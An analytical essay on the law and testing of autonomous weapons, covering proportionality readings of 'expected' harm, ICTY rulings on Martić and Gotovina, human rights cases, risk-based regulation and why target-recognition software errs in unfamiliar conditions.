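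The argument from existing law depends heavily on legal review. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that set a 10-day target for lawyers to finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon after receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also directed commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so the 10-day target may have changed. Ten days may be plenty for reviewing a gun that fires at small drones over a base, but it would be very short for opaque software that selects vehicles on a road. The memo doesn't cover such software, but the pressure to field weapons quickly extends beyond counter-drone weapons. The Pentagon wants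 a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) had already concluded in March that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. Its evidence was that the Pentagon would not accept Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons. That dispute shows that the Pentagon wants to keep the option open, but it is weak evidence of how rigorously the Pentagon would test such a weapon. Still, a safeguard that one administration can redraft in 90 days gives other countries little assurance, and a treaty would be harder to undo.

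### Machines compared with soldiers

Some opponents of a ban argue that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, thinks the critics imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, is immune to fear and anger, and reliably carries out decisions. Decades of psychological research show that biases, emotions and physical limits distort people's decisions, especially under danger and uncertainty. Since sensors and AI are improving quickly, Heller considers it only a matter of time before machines comply with the law of war "better than human soldiers ever have or ever will".

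Heller also denies that machines decide to kill. They carry out targeting rules that people gave them, so the decision belongs to whoever chose the kinds of people and objects to target. This is a fair answer to the objection that only a human may decide to take a life, but not to the objection about unpredictability. According to a passage Heller quotes in support, a system may behave in ways nobody foresaw during development or at deployment. In such a case, a person has still decided to use force, but without the foresight of harm that the rules on attacks require.

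Humans make targeting errors. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers with powerful scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire. The team fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

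Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but does not conclude that a machine should have made the decision. On this view, a soldier in close combat has to work out whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and more data and computing power will not give a machine the judgement to do so. This is a prediction about technology, like Heller's, and rapid progress in AI makes firm predictions either way risky.

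Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in "low-clutter environments" such as high altitude and the open ocean. The case for such weapons is strongest there. A missile-defence system looks for a few kinds of fast-moving object against a fairly empty background, and its makers can fire similar objects at it in trials. Schmitt and Thurnher pointed to Israel's Iron Dome, which can operate automatically and had been very effective against rockets from Gaza. But a commander can infer almost nothing from a good record against rockets about how well another system will distinguish an army truck from a farmer's.

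A fair comparison of human and machine error would give both the same task, with similar targets, surroundings, enemy deception and rules of engagement. Otherwise machines that work over the sea will look better than infantry fighting in towns. The humans should have modern sensors and decision-support software, because an officer with those tools is the realistic alternative to an autonomous weapon. The data would have to include occasions when the humans or machines held fire, since records of strikes alone cannot show how often they correctly spared a civilian. Independent investigators would need to establish whom the strikes killed. Researchers would also need to count missed military targets separately from wrongful strikes, because a weapon can avoid wrongful strikes by firing less.

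Researchers would also need many cases. Suppose people strike the wrong target in 2 percent of decisions and machines in 1 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need roughly 2,300 independent decisions by people and another 2,300 by machines. Machine errors may not be independent, since every copy of a weapon can share the same fault. Military Times reported that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that small changes in input can substantially change the outputs of statistical AI systems. The whole fleet could therefore fail under a particular condition even if its average error rate is low.

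A lower error rate per strike does not necessarily mean less harm overall. If soldiers make 100 strikes with a 4 percent error rate, they hit the wrong target about 4 times. If machines have half that error rate but make 500 strikes in the same period, they hit it about 10 times. The Pentagon expects AI to increase the tempo of operations, according to its new targeting doctrine, so the number of strikes matters as well as the error rate.

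Heller's forecast rests on known human failings and the pace of technical progress, not on a measured comparison of this kind. Armed forces may hold matched results for particular tasks, such as missile defence, but American public records are unlikely to contain them. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended, and that the department had lost or reassigned staff working on the problem. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the September hearing that the military had limited ability to tell whether AI contributes to wrongful targeting, according to Military Times. Without better data, the general claim that machines make fewer unlawful strikes than soldiers is unproven, and so is the opposite claim.

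### Regulating by level of risk

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues point out in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that there is no comprehensive regulation of these weapons and that, as a result, few measures effectively reduce the risks. They do not argue that existing law is enough. They disagree with supporters of a simple ban on unpredictable weapons about where to draw the line.

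They define the predictability problem as the limited certainty with which anyone can predict how an autonomous weapon will behave after deployment. Real weapons fall on a spectrum between mechanical systems that hardly adapt to their surroundings and systems so erratic that no military would or should deploy them. The ICRC's proposed ban sets no figure for predictability, so a regulator needs some method for deciding how much is enough.

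Blanchard and colleagues would not judge predictability alone. A highly unpredictable weapon, or a highly unpredictable part of one, might be acceptable if it could do hardly any harm. They would instead assess the magnitude of the risk, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, using a framework adapted from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The framework has four determinants:

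- Hazard is the potential source of harm, including the weapon's payload, range, ability to adapt and vulnerability to deception.
- Exposure covers the people and things within the weapon's reach, such as civilians, other troops, power plants and groundwater.
- Vulnerability is how badly harm would affect them. A person who depends on a medical device may suffer more from a power cut, for instance.
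- Response covers measures that reduce the risk, such as time limits, remote deactivation, audits and geofencing (software boundaries that keep a weapon out of an area).

These factors can reinforce one another. A malfunction may set off a chain of unintended attacks, which is harder to stop at long range because the supervisor knows less about what is happening.

A regulator would place the resulting risk on a matrix of likelihood and severity and compare it with a tolerance threshold. The regulator would also consider the quality of the data, assumptions and scientific understanding behind the risk estimate. The weapon could then be prohibited, acceptable on conditions, or broadly acceptable. British safety regulation similarly divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable.

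In the example of the radar-hunting munition over the crowded coast (which is not from the paper), a strike on the civilian airfield would be severe, and shared radio frequencies make it fairly likely, so a regulator might prohibit that use. A geofence around the airfield and a one-hour limit could lower the likelihood enough to make the use conditionally acceptable. But if the only evidence that the geofence works came from desert trials without jamming, the background knowledge would be poor and the regulator should distrust the lower estimate.

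The framework could support a treaty instead of replacing one. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that it could help negotiators who want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, by showing which weapons belong in each category. States in the Geneva talks endorsed part of the idea in 2019, when they affirmed that risk assessments and mitigation measures should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying weapons based on emerging technologies.

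A lawyer might object that the law of war does not judge every violation by its level of risk. A weapon that nobody can direct at a military objective is unlawful even if it is expected to kill few people. Proportionality also depends on the military advantage of a particular attack, while a risk threshold applies to a type of weapon in a type of setting, so a weapon below the threshold could still be used in a disproportionate attack. Risk thresholds can therefore add to the rules on attacks but cannot replace them.

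The method also needs estimates of likelihood, which are hardest to make for the least predictable weapons. A regulator can record that background knowledge is poor, but would still lack an estimate. The cautious course would be to prohibit a weapon when nobody can estimate its risk with reasonable confidence and the possible harm is serious. For dangerous weapons, that rule would have much the same effect as the ICRC's ban.

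### Who may set a tolerable risk for the world

Calculating the size of a risk does not settle whether anyone should accept it. A 1 in 5 chance of killing one civilian and a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 200 both give 0.2 expected deaths, yet many people would judge them very differently. Blanchard and colleagues use the term "risk appetite" for the amount of risk that an organisation or person will accept in pursuit of their objectives. They want the affected community to set it by deliberating in a legitimate forum that includes many kinds of stakeholder, taking account of the community's values, goals, cultural practices and expectations.

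The paper acknowledges that such a community is much harder to define for the whole world than for one country. When a country decides how much risk to accept from chemical plants, its citizens share some of the benefits as well as the dangers, and can usually vote against the officials who set the limit. In war, the attacking state gains the military advantage while civilians in another country may bear most of the risk. The paper notes that people with disabilities, marginalised communities and populations in the Global South may face increased risks from these weapons. They would probably choose a lower risk threshold than the armed forces using the weapons, and the framework provides no way to decide whose preference should count for more.

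The difficulty would remain whichever voting rule the forum used. A single military power could block a strict threshold if the forum needed consensus, as the Geneva talks do, while outvoted powers might refuse to take part if a majority could decide. States would probably find it easier to agree about weapons too unpredictable for any of them to tolerate, but those weapons are likely to be so erratic that armed forces already have little reason to deploy them.

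## How much error the law of war and human rights law allow

A government can adopt a risk threshold as policy, but neither the law of war nor human rights law contains one. No treaty specifies what share of strikes may go wrong, how far a weapon may miss, or how many civilian deaths the destruction of a tank can justify. A known chance of error therefore does not by itself make an attack unlawful, since that would make all artillery fire unlawful. Under the law of war, an attack becomes unlawful if the attacker skips feasible precautions, cannot aim the weapon at a military objective, or goes ahead despite expecting excessive harm to civilians.

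The rules on doubtful targets are no more exact. In case of doubt, Additional Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian and that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not a military objective. According to the ICRC, the attacker must then judge whether there are sufficient indicators in the particular situation to warrant an attack. An engineer who builds an image recogniser must choose a confidence score above which the weapon will strike, but the Protocol gives no basis for choosing 99 percent over 90.

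Vestner (2024) writes in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that the law is imprecise and leaves a "reasonable commander" wide discretion, while programmers have to convert its qualitative judgements into precise parameters. Vestner expects the use of AI to make the law more definite over time. That may happen, but an army that writes a numerical limit into its software only records its own view of the law. Another army could choose a laxer limit, and the treaty would not settle which was right.

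### Three readings of "expected" harm

The proportionality rule covers harm that an attack "may be expected to cause". In statistics, expected harm is the average over many repetitions of the attack, while in everyday English it is the harm that will probably happen. The ICRC interprets the phrase more broadly than everyday English does, requiring attackers to consider all reasonably foreseeable harm, direct and indirect.

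Suppose a strike on a lawful target, such as a military truck, has a 2 percent chance of killing five bystanders and otherwise kills none. The average is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 deaths, and the most likely outcome is that no bystander dies. The reasonably foreseeable harm is a 1 in 50 chance that five people die.

The total for all 100 strikes depends on whether the errors are independent. If they are, on average two strikes go wrong and ten bystanders die. The chance that nobody dies is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. The chance of 25 or more deaths is about 5 percent, and the chance of 50 or more is about 1 in 30,000.

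Now suppose the errors all come from one software fault, and there is a 2 percent chance that every copy of the weapon has it. In that case, every strike kills five bystanders and 500 people die. Otherwise, no copy has the fault and nobody dies. The average is still ten deaths, because 0.02 × 500 = 10.

| Reading of "expected" | One strike | 100 strikes, independent errors | 100 strikes, one shared fault |
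|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.1 deaths | 10 deaths | 10 deaths |
| Likeliest outcome | No deaths | 10 deaths | No deaths |
| Reasonably foreseeable | 2% chance of 5 deaths | 87% chance of some deaths, 5% chance of 25 or more | 2% chance of 500 deaths |

An officer who considered only the most likely outcome could ignore almost any risk below 50 percent. In the shared-fault case, the officer would record no expected deaths for an operation with a 1 in 50 chance of killing 500 people. This approach is hard to reconcile with the phrase "may be expected", which is looser than "will probably cause", or with the separate duty to take all feasible precautions to minimise harm.

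The average gives small risks some weight. But an officer who sees only an average of ten deaths cannot tell whether a few deaths are almost certain or a massacre is possible but unlikely, and has no reason to investigate whether the strikes share a fault.

The ICRC's reading, which requires the officer to consider the 500 deaths, fits the treaty best of the three, but it does not settle how much to discount a harm for being unlikely. Counting the 500 deaths in full could forbid the whole operation over a 2 percent risk, while multiplying them by their probability gives the average again. The officer needs to know both the size of the possible harm and its probability, and must then make a judgement, because the treaty gives no formula.

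The figure of 500 also depends on nobody stopping the operation. If the strikes come one after another and someone notices that the first has killed five people, 2 percent is no longer a reasonable estimate for the next one, because the deaths are evidence of a fault that may affect all the remaining strikes. The officer may then have a duty to suspend the attack. An army that launches all 100 weapons at once loses the chance to discover the fault in one weapon before the others are launched.

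### One strike or the whole attack

States have long disagreed about whether to judge proportionality strike by strike. The ICRC lists ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, that say military advantage must be assessed for the attack "as a whole and not only from isolated or particular parts". The US military takes the same position in its law of war manual. One strike's value can depend on the others, as in a coordinated assault on an air-defence network.

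These statements address how to count the advantage but not the harm. A lawyer could exploit this by weighing the 0.1 deaths expected from one strike against the value of the entire operation, which would make almost no strike seem excessive. The ICRC avoids this by counting only each strike's own contribution to the operation. An attacker who instead counts the advantage of all 100 strikes together should also count the harm of all 100.

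If "expected" deaths means the average, it often makes little difference whether an officer judges each strike alone or all 100 together. When every truck has the same military value, 0.1 deaths for one truck is the same ratio as 10 deaths for 100 trucks. The choice matters a great deal if "expected" means the most likely outcome. An officer could then approve 100 independent strikes one by one, each "expected" to kill nobody, while knowing that there is an 87 percent chance of somebody dying. If a shared fault made all 100 strikes go wrong, they could kill 500 bystanders. An officer who judges each strike alone would never consider that figure under any reading of "expected", because no single strike can kill more than five.

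Judging only the whole attack, on the other hand, can hide a disproportionate strike within it. Suppose 99 of the trucks carry ammunition and the last stands empty beside a crowded school. The military advantage of the whole operation may seem to outweigh the expected civilian harm, but that doesn't justify the strike beside the school. The ICRC also insists that an "attack as a whole" must be a finite event with defined limits. Otherwise a commander could weigh civilian deaths against the value of winning the war.

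It is sensible to make both assessments for autonomous weapons, but even together they don't cover all of the risk. An army may use the same software in dozens of unrelated attacks over several years, and a fault in it could cause far more deaths across those attacks than any one commander had to consider. The lawyers and testers who review the weapon before the army adopts it can better deal with that risk, since they assess the weapon rather than a single operation.

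### Rockets on Zagreb

One case before the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN court for crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s, directly concerned inaccurate weapons. The ICTY (2007) convicted Milan Martić, president of a breakaway Serb republic in Croatia, of ordering rocket attacks on Zagreb on 2 and 3 May 1995, just after Croatia launched an offensive against the republic. The attacks killed seven people and injured more than 200.

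The weapon was the M-87 Orkan, an unguided rocket designed mainly against soldiers and armoured vehicles. Each rocket released 288 bomblets at a height of 800 to 1,000 metres, and each bomblet contained 420 pellets that could kill at up to ten metres. The bomblets from one rocket covered about two hectares. The rocket's maximum range was 50 kilometres, and at that distance it could miss by about 1,000 metres in any direction. Martić's forces fired from 47 to 51 kilometres away.

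The defence argued that Zagreb contained military targets, including the defence ministry and an airport. The army's report listed both among the targets it had fired at on the first day, along with the presidential palace. The judges found that the attack hit only one of these, the airport, where one bomblet landed in a car park. They called the presence of military targets irrelevant because the Orkan, given its characteristics and the range from which it was fired, was "incapable of hitting specific targets", and they concluded that it was an indiscriminate weapon. Martić received a single sentence of 35 years for these and many other crimes.

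Martić argued on appeal that the Orkan rocket was precise even at long range, that the targets were large, and that a politician without military expertise could not have known what it would do. The ICTY (2008) upheld the convictions for Zagreb. The trial judges had said that the Orkan is an indiscriminate weapon, but the appeal judges described the trial finding more narrowly, saying that it "was used as an indiscriminate weapon". The narrower version is easier to defend because the same rocket fired from a much shorter distance at tanks in an empty field might have been lawful.

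This reasoning would apply readily to an autonomous weapon. A court could convict an officer for launching the hypothetical radar-hunting munition over the crowded coast without deciding whether its use over open sea was lawful. The presence of a real enemy radar would not protect the officer from conviction if the munition could not reliably pick it out.

The trial judges also found that those involved already knew the effects of firing the Orkan at Zagreb by 2 May, and that before the second day's attack, news coverage of the first had made the full impact known "beyond doubt". An officer who keeps using an autonomous weapon after reports of wrongful strikes would be in a similar position.

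But the case is a poor guide to smaller errors. It combined an error of a kilometre with a cluster warhead over a capital city, which is extreme, so the judges did not have to decide whether 300 metres would have been acceptable. They also had firing tables and an expert who could work out the spread at each distance. An autonomous weapon's worst mistakes may come from confusing one object with another, and there may be no equivalent of a firing table for such mistakes.

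The appeal judgment also separates criminal guilt from the lawfulness of an attack. To be guilty of ordering a crime, a person must be aware, when giving the order, of a "substantial likelihood" that someone will commit a crime in carrying it out. The appeal judges recalled an earlier ruling that "knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". The tribunal put no percentage on a substantial likelihood. An officer who knew of a 2 percent chance that a weapon would attack civilians would probably escape conviction under this test, even if the officer's state had broken its duty to take precautions.

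### The 200-metre margin in Gotovina

In another case, the tribunal's trial judges did use a number, but the appeals judges rejected it. Ante Gotovina was the Croatian general in charge of the southern part of Operation Storm, the offensive that retook the Serb-held Krajina region in August 1995. The trial judges had to decide whether Croatian gunners had aimed at military targets in four towns or at the towns themselves.

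The judges measured how far each shell had landed from the nearest target they considered legitimate. According to the International Crimes Database's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač*, they assumed that a shell landing within 200 metres had been aimed at that target. They took a shell that landed further away as evidence that the gunners had deliberately fired at something else. Partly on this basis, they convicted Gotovina in 2011, together with Mladen Markač, who had commanded Croatia's special police.

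The appeal in the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač* (2012) depended largely on the 200-metre standard. The defence cited testimony that allowed for an error of 400 metres and raised the possibility that some weapons had malfunctioned. According to the ICTY's summary of the ruling, all five appeal judges agreed that the trial judges had erred in deriving the standard, because the trial judgment did not indicate that any evidence suggested such a margin.

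Three of the five judges acquitted both men on all counts, while Fausto Pocar and Carmel Agius dissented, according to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal. The majority thought that the Croatian army might have been firing at targets of opportunity, such as moving military or police vehicles, so a shell landing far from any fixed target did not prove that the gunners had aimed at civilians.

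Agius thought the attack on the town of Knin looked unlawful even without the 200-metre standard. According to SENSE's account of the dissent, at least 900 projectiles fell all over the town in a day and a half, and the trial judges had not found that anyone there was resisting. At least 50 landed between 300 and 700 metres from the nearest military target. Gotovina's artillery commander had testified that the margin of error was below 200 metres, which would mean the trial judges' standard favoured the accused.

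The appeal judges rejected the figure of 200 metres, and their ruling establishes that a court needs evidence for any margin of error it applies. They didn't set another figure, so lawyers can't cite the case for the view that 200 metres is too strict a limit, or that 400 is acceptable. The acquittal also doesn't establish that the shelling was lawful, since the prosecution had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

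That could make wrongful strikes by autonomous weapons hard to prosecute. The army that used the weapon and the company that built it will hold most of the evidence about its errors in particular conditions. The defence can also make the argument about targets of opportunity more easily when the weapon searches for targets itself, by suggesting that a military vehicle was passing. Prosecutors could test that suggestion only if the weapon had recorded what its sensors detected and someone had kept the record.

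### Imprecise weapons before human rights courts

Human rights courts decide whether a state broke its obligations, so they can examine how officials planned an operation without proof that any individual meant to commit a crime. In *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights considered Russia's bombing of Katyr-Yurt, a village in Chechnya, in February 2000. A large group of Chechen fighters had entered the village, which was full of civilians, including people displaced from elsewhere. Russian aircraft dropped unguided high-explosive bombs that could cause damage more than a kilometre away. The applicant's son and three nieces died as the family tried to leave.

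The court accepted that the fighters' presence might have justified lethal force. It still found that Russia had violated the right to life, because commanders had not planned and carried out the operation with the necessary care for civilians. Russia had declared neither martial law nor a state of emergency in Chechnya, and had not invoked the treaty's provision for suspending some obligations in wartime. The judges therefore applied peacetime standards. They found that using such bombs in a populated area without first evacuating the civilians was incompatible with the caution they expected from a law enforcement body in a democratic society.

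The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled on a similar attack in *Santo Domingo Massacre v. Colombia*, two weeks after the Gotovina acquittal in November 2012. In December 1998, during fighting with guerrillas nearby, a Colombian air force helicopter had dropped a cluster device made up of six fragmentation bombs on the village of Santo Domingo, killing 17 people, six of them children, and injuring 27. The court used the law of war to interpret the right to life and found that Colombia had violated that right. It held that dropping such a deadly and imprecise device in or near the village breached the duty of precaution. The judges did not assess proportionality, since the bombs had hit no military objective whose value the court could weigh against the deaths.

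Both courts based their findings on the choice of weapon for a particular place. A state that sends an autonomous weapon into a village could face the same criticism if its officials knew, or should have known, how often the weapon confuses civilians with fighters. Victims would not have to show that the officer in charge foresaw the specific mistake.

The two rulings have limits as precedents for autonomous weapons. Everyone involved could have known that unguided bombs are imprecise, but a state might plausibly claim that an autonomous weapon's mistake surprised it. Both states were also operating on their own territory, whereas many autonomous weapons would probably be used in other countries. Lawyers disagree much more about when human rights treaties bind a state that fires into another country.

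### The stricter test for police

Outside armed conflict, human rights law applies and the law of war does not. UN standards adopted in 1979 and 1990 allow police to use force only when strictly necessary and in proportion to the threat. Police may use firearms only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or in a few similarly grave situations, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. Intentional lethal use of firearms is allowed only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

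Under these rules, the 100 strikes on trucks would be unlawful from the start. The value of destroying a truck cannot offset even a small risk to bystanders unless the strike is needed to protect someone's life. Human rights law does still allow some risk of error. A police marksman with a 2 percent chance of hitting a hostage may lawfully fire at a gunman who is about to kill the hostage, if there is no safer way to prevent the killing.

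In General Comment 36 (2019), the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions (quoted in Human Rights Watch, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, 2025). It holds that states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life. This falls short of a ban, but it leaves the burden of proof with those who want the weapons. States treat the committee's comments as less binding than the treaty itself.

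The comment lists "lack of predictability" among the features that can make a killing arbitrary. The phrase probably refers to whether people can foresee how the authorities will treat them under the law, so it gives only limited support to an argument against unpredictable weapons.

The UN bodies have gone further on protests. In 2020 the committee's General Comment 37 stated that fully autonomous weapons able to use lethal force on participants without meaningful human intervention "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". That year Michelle Bachelet, then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, endorsed a broader rule that also covers less-lethal force, such as rubber bullets or tear gas. In 2021 she repeated the UN Secretary-General's call for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

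### The rights case against autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch's April 2025 report, published with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that autonomous weapons conflict with the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and a remedy, and with the principles of human dignity and non-discrimination. Some of these arguments would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

The argument about the right to life is based on the standards for police use of force. A machine might miss the tone of voice or facial expression that an officer would use to judge whether a threat is real. People might also behave differently in front of a machine, and it could mistake their fear for aggression. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could judge how much force a situation calls for, or talk someone into putting down a knife, which an officer should try before shooting.

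The report hedges these predictions with phrases such as "it seems unlikely", and the one about conversation already looks doubtful. An officer may shoot in self-defence, but a robot has no life to protect, so it could wait longer, move closer and risk damage, an advantage the report doesn't explore. For the same reason, police could not justify lethal force merely to save the robot.

Human Rights Watch makes a stronger case on protests. An assembly keeps its legal protection even if demonstrators wear helmets or gas masks, carry mock weapons, or push and shove. Police must distinguish violent protesters from peaceful ones who may be standing next to them, and people who start fights from people who hit back. The report adds that people may stay at home if they believe armed machines will be watching, and that an abusive government could benefit from that fear without ever using the weapons.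 A low error rate would not remove this effect, and better software might even increase it, since protesters have more reason to fear a machine that can recognise them.

According to the report, respect for human dignity depends on the process behind a killing as well as its result, and that process needs someone who understands the value of a life. A machine that reduces people to data points lacks this understanding, even if it always selects lawful targets. Because this argument does not depend on error, evidence that machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers does not answer it.

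Critics of the dignity argument can reply that the people whom a more accurate weapon would spare also have dignity, as well as a right to life. If a machine killed half as many civilians as the alternative, its opponents would have to justify putting the manner of killing above the survival of the civilians it would spare. A gunner who fires an artillery shell from 20 kilometres away also gives no individual consideration to the people it kills, and the law of war allows such killings. The dignity argument is stronger in policing, where the law requires officers to consider each person individually before shooting.

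The discrimination argument is that errors may fall more heavily on some groups than others. Human Rights Watch cites research on three commercial AI systems that classified people by gender. Their error rates were at most 0.8 percent for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were above 20 percent in one system and above 34 percent in the other two. Human Rights Watch also warns that a weapon trained on military records, in which most fighters are men, might identify young men as combatants too often.

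An overall error rate can conceal such differences. If a system errs on 0.5 percent of the people in a group that makes up four-fifths of the population, and on 8 percent of everyone else, its overall error rate is 2 percent, but the second group faces 16 times the risk of the first. Proportionality alone would not reveal this disparity, since it concerns the total harm.

The gender figures date from 2018 and come from a task quite unlike targeting, so they are weak evidence of the error rates of any current weapon. Developers can also measure and reduce a bias in software, which is harder to do with a soldier's prejudice. Human Rights Watch answers that people can learn to check their biases and can face consequences for them. It also points out that collecting more data on minorities to correct a system may subject them to more surveillance.

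The last argument concerns the right to a remedy, which obliges states to investigate and prosecute serious violations and to compensate victims. Nobody can punish a machine, and a commander is responsible for subordinates' crimes only if the commander knew or should have known of them and failed to act. Human Rights Watch thinks this condition will often not be met when a machine does something its operator could not foresee. In the United States, legal immunities for military contractors would also block many civil claims against manufacturers.

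The gap is probably narrower than the report suggests. Martić was convicted for ordering a rocket attack, and the court did not need to treat the rockets as his subordinates. A court could similarly convict an officer for launching a weapon that the officer knew could not be aimed. A state can also owe compensation when no individual is guilty of a crime. The hardest cases are those in which an officer knowingly took a small but real risk of a wrongful strike. Criminal courts would usually acquit the officer, and victims would depend on the willingness of the state that harmed them to investigate and pay.

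Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the rules on precautions require an analysis but do not specify that a person must perform it, and that machines may one day do it as well as people or better. This challenges the assumption, behind much of the human rights case against autonomous weapons, that only human judgement can satisfy the law. Jensen also thinks states' views differ too widely for anyone to claim that the law already requires human judgement in targeting decisions.

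Jensen's argument is about the law of war, and it is more persuasive there than in policing. The 1979 and 1990 standards are addressed to law enforcement officials and recommend training them in persuasion, negotiation and mediation. The UN Human Rights Committee opposes letting machines take these officials' place, at least at protests, though a government could try to argue that this is allowed. By contrast, the rights to assembly and equal treatment hardly arise for a ship's gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea, and the acceptable rate of error depends almost entirely on the law of war.

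## How far a weapon's behaviour can be predicted and tested

A limit on error is useful only if someone can find out how often a weapon makes errors. The ICRC doubts that users can know this for some autonomous weapons and wants to ban those weapons. The Pentagon's directive relies on testing to make weapons predictable enough. The value of testing depends on what makes a weapon behave unexpectedly.

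Conn and Bode observe in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* (2025) that states wrote the law of war for weapons that commanders understood well enough to know what results to expect. Even fairly simple automation has produced results they didn't expect, as when air defence systems shot down civilian aircraft and hit friendly forces. People have even more trouble predicting when AI will fail, because it doesn't process information as they do.

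### Where unpredictable behaviour comes from

Suppose a munition circles over a road, photographs the vehicles below and dives at any tank. Something can go wrong at every step, from taking the photograph to diving.

Heat haze, vibration and electronic noise make a sensor's pictures of the same parked tank differ slightly, and using a different make of camera changes them more. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports tests of software that finds drones in thermal-camera recordings. On one dataset, the rate of false detections was 0.03 for software trained on recordings from that dataset and 0.76 for software trained on other datasets. Differences in how cameras represent heat may explain part of such gaps, but the scenes and viewing angles also differed.

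Recognition software then gives the picture a score for each kind of object it was trained to recognise, such as 0.91 for a tank, 0.06 for a truck and 0.03 for a bus. The munition dives if the tank score passes a threshold that engineers have chosen. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed tanks but more strikes on trucks and buses. A score of 0.91 doesn't guarantee that the software is right 91 percent of the time, even though the scores look like probabilities. Many such programs also have no "none of these" option, so they label an unfamiliar vehicle as one of the kinds they were trained on.

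Software often does worse in conditions unlike its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes changes in the inputs, such as their brightness or contrast, from changes in the correct label for the same input. Snow on the road changes the inputs, and training on more pictures can help with that. More pictures won't help if the enemy starts moving troops in civilian buses, because the buses look the same as before but some have become military objectives.

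Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, found that software that does very well in tests can become much less accurate when the surroundings change. Shaya trained neural networks to identify vehicles in radar images, and accuracy was 99.1 percent on a standard set of ten military vehicles. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, which removed the vehicle and left only a thin frame of ground. A network trained on these images named the vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The ground around each type of vehicle looked alike in the training and test images, so the network could identify the vehicle from the ground alone.

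A newer set of radar images covers 40 models of civilian vehicle in several kinds of terrain. The network's accuracy was 96.8 percent in the terrain it was trained on and 22.8 percent in new terrain. Hiding the background raised accuracy in the new terrain to 30.8 percent, so the background had caused some of the errors. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the radar's downward viewing angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest angle in the training data, and 26 percent when it differed by 45 degrees. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because the test counts it as an error to confuse two models of car, which no munition needs to distinguish.

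Collecting more training data can make some errors worse. Shaya added training pictures from a new angle for most of the vehicle models but not for a few. Accuracy on those few was 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when no model had pictures from that angle. The network mostly mistook them for models it had seen from that angle. An army that added pictures of tanks from a new angle, but not of buses, might therefore make its munition more likely to attack buses.

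Software that keeps learning after activation may come to differ from the version that testers examined. Blanchard and colleagues point out that such learning can improve performance, but they also list data poisoning among the hazards. In data poisoning, an enemy corrupts the data a system learns from.

Swarms are hard to predict because their drones interact, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of drones. Ten drones that share information form 45 pairs in which each drone can influence the other, and 50 drones form 1,225. An army can test its own drones together, but it usually can't test them against the enemy's automated defences, because the enemy keeps their software secret.

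Language models, the software behind chatbots, are deliberately run with some randomness. At each step the model calculates probabilities for the possible next words, and the program usually draws one at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Engineers can remove most of this variation by making the program always choose the most likely word, but the answer can still be wrong.

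### Random errors and fixed faults

Sensor noise and word sampling are random in the ordinary sense, because the outcome varies even when the user holds everything else constant. Testers can measure random errors by repeating the same trial.

A trained image recogniser normally gives the same output whenever it receives exactly the same picture, so testers learn no more from a thousand repeats than from one. They have to vary the pictures, because nobody can read the software's millions of numbers and work out what it will do with a new picture. In the field, errors from noise mix with errors from the software, because noise changes each picture slightly and can change the label on a borderline vehicle from "truck" to "tank".

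The same fault can produce different error rates in different conditions. The network in Shaya's experiment was wrong about 3 percent of the time in familiar terrain and 77 percent of the time in new terrain, so any overall error rate depends on how much of each the testers include. An officer who knows only the overall rate can't predict how the weapon will perform on a particular road.

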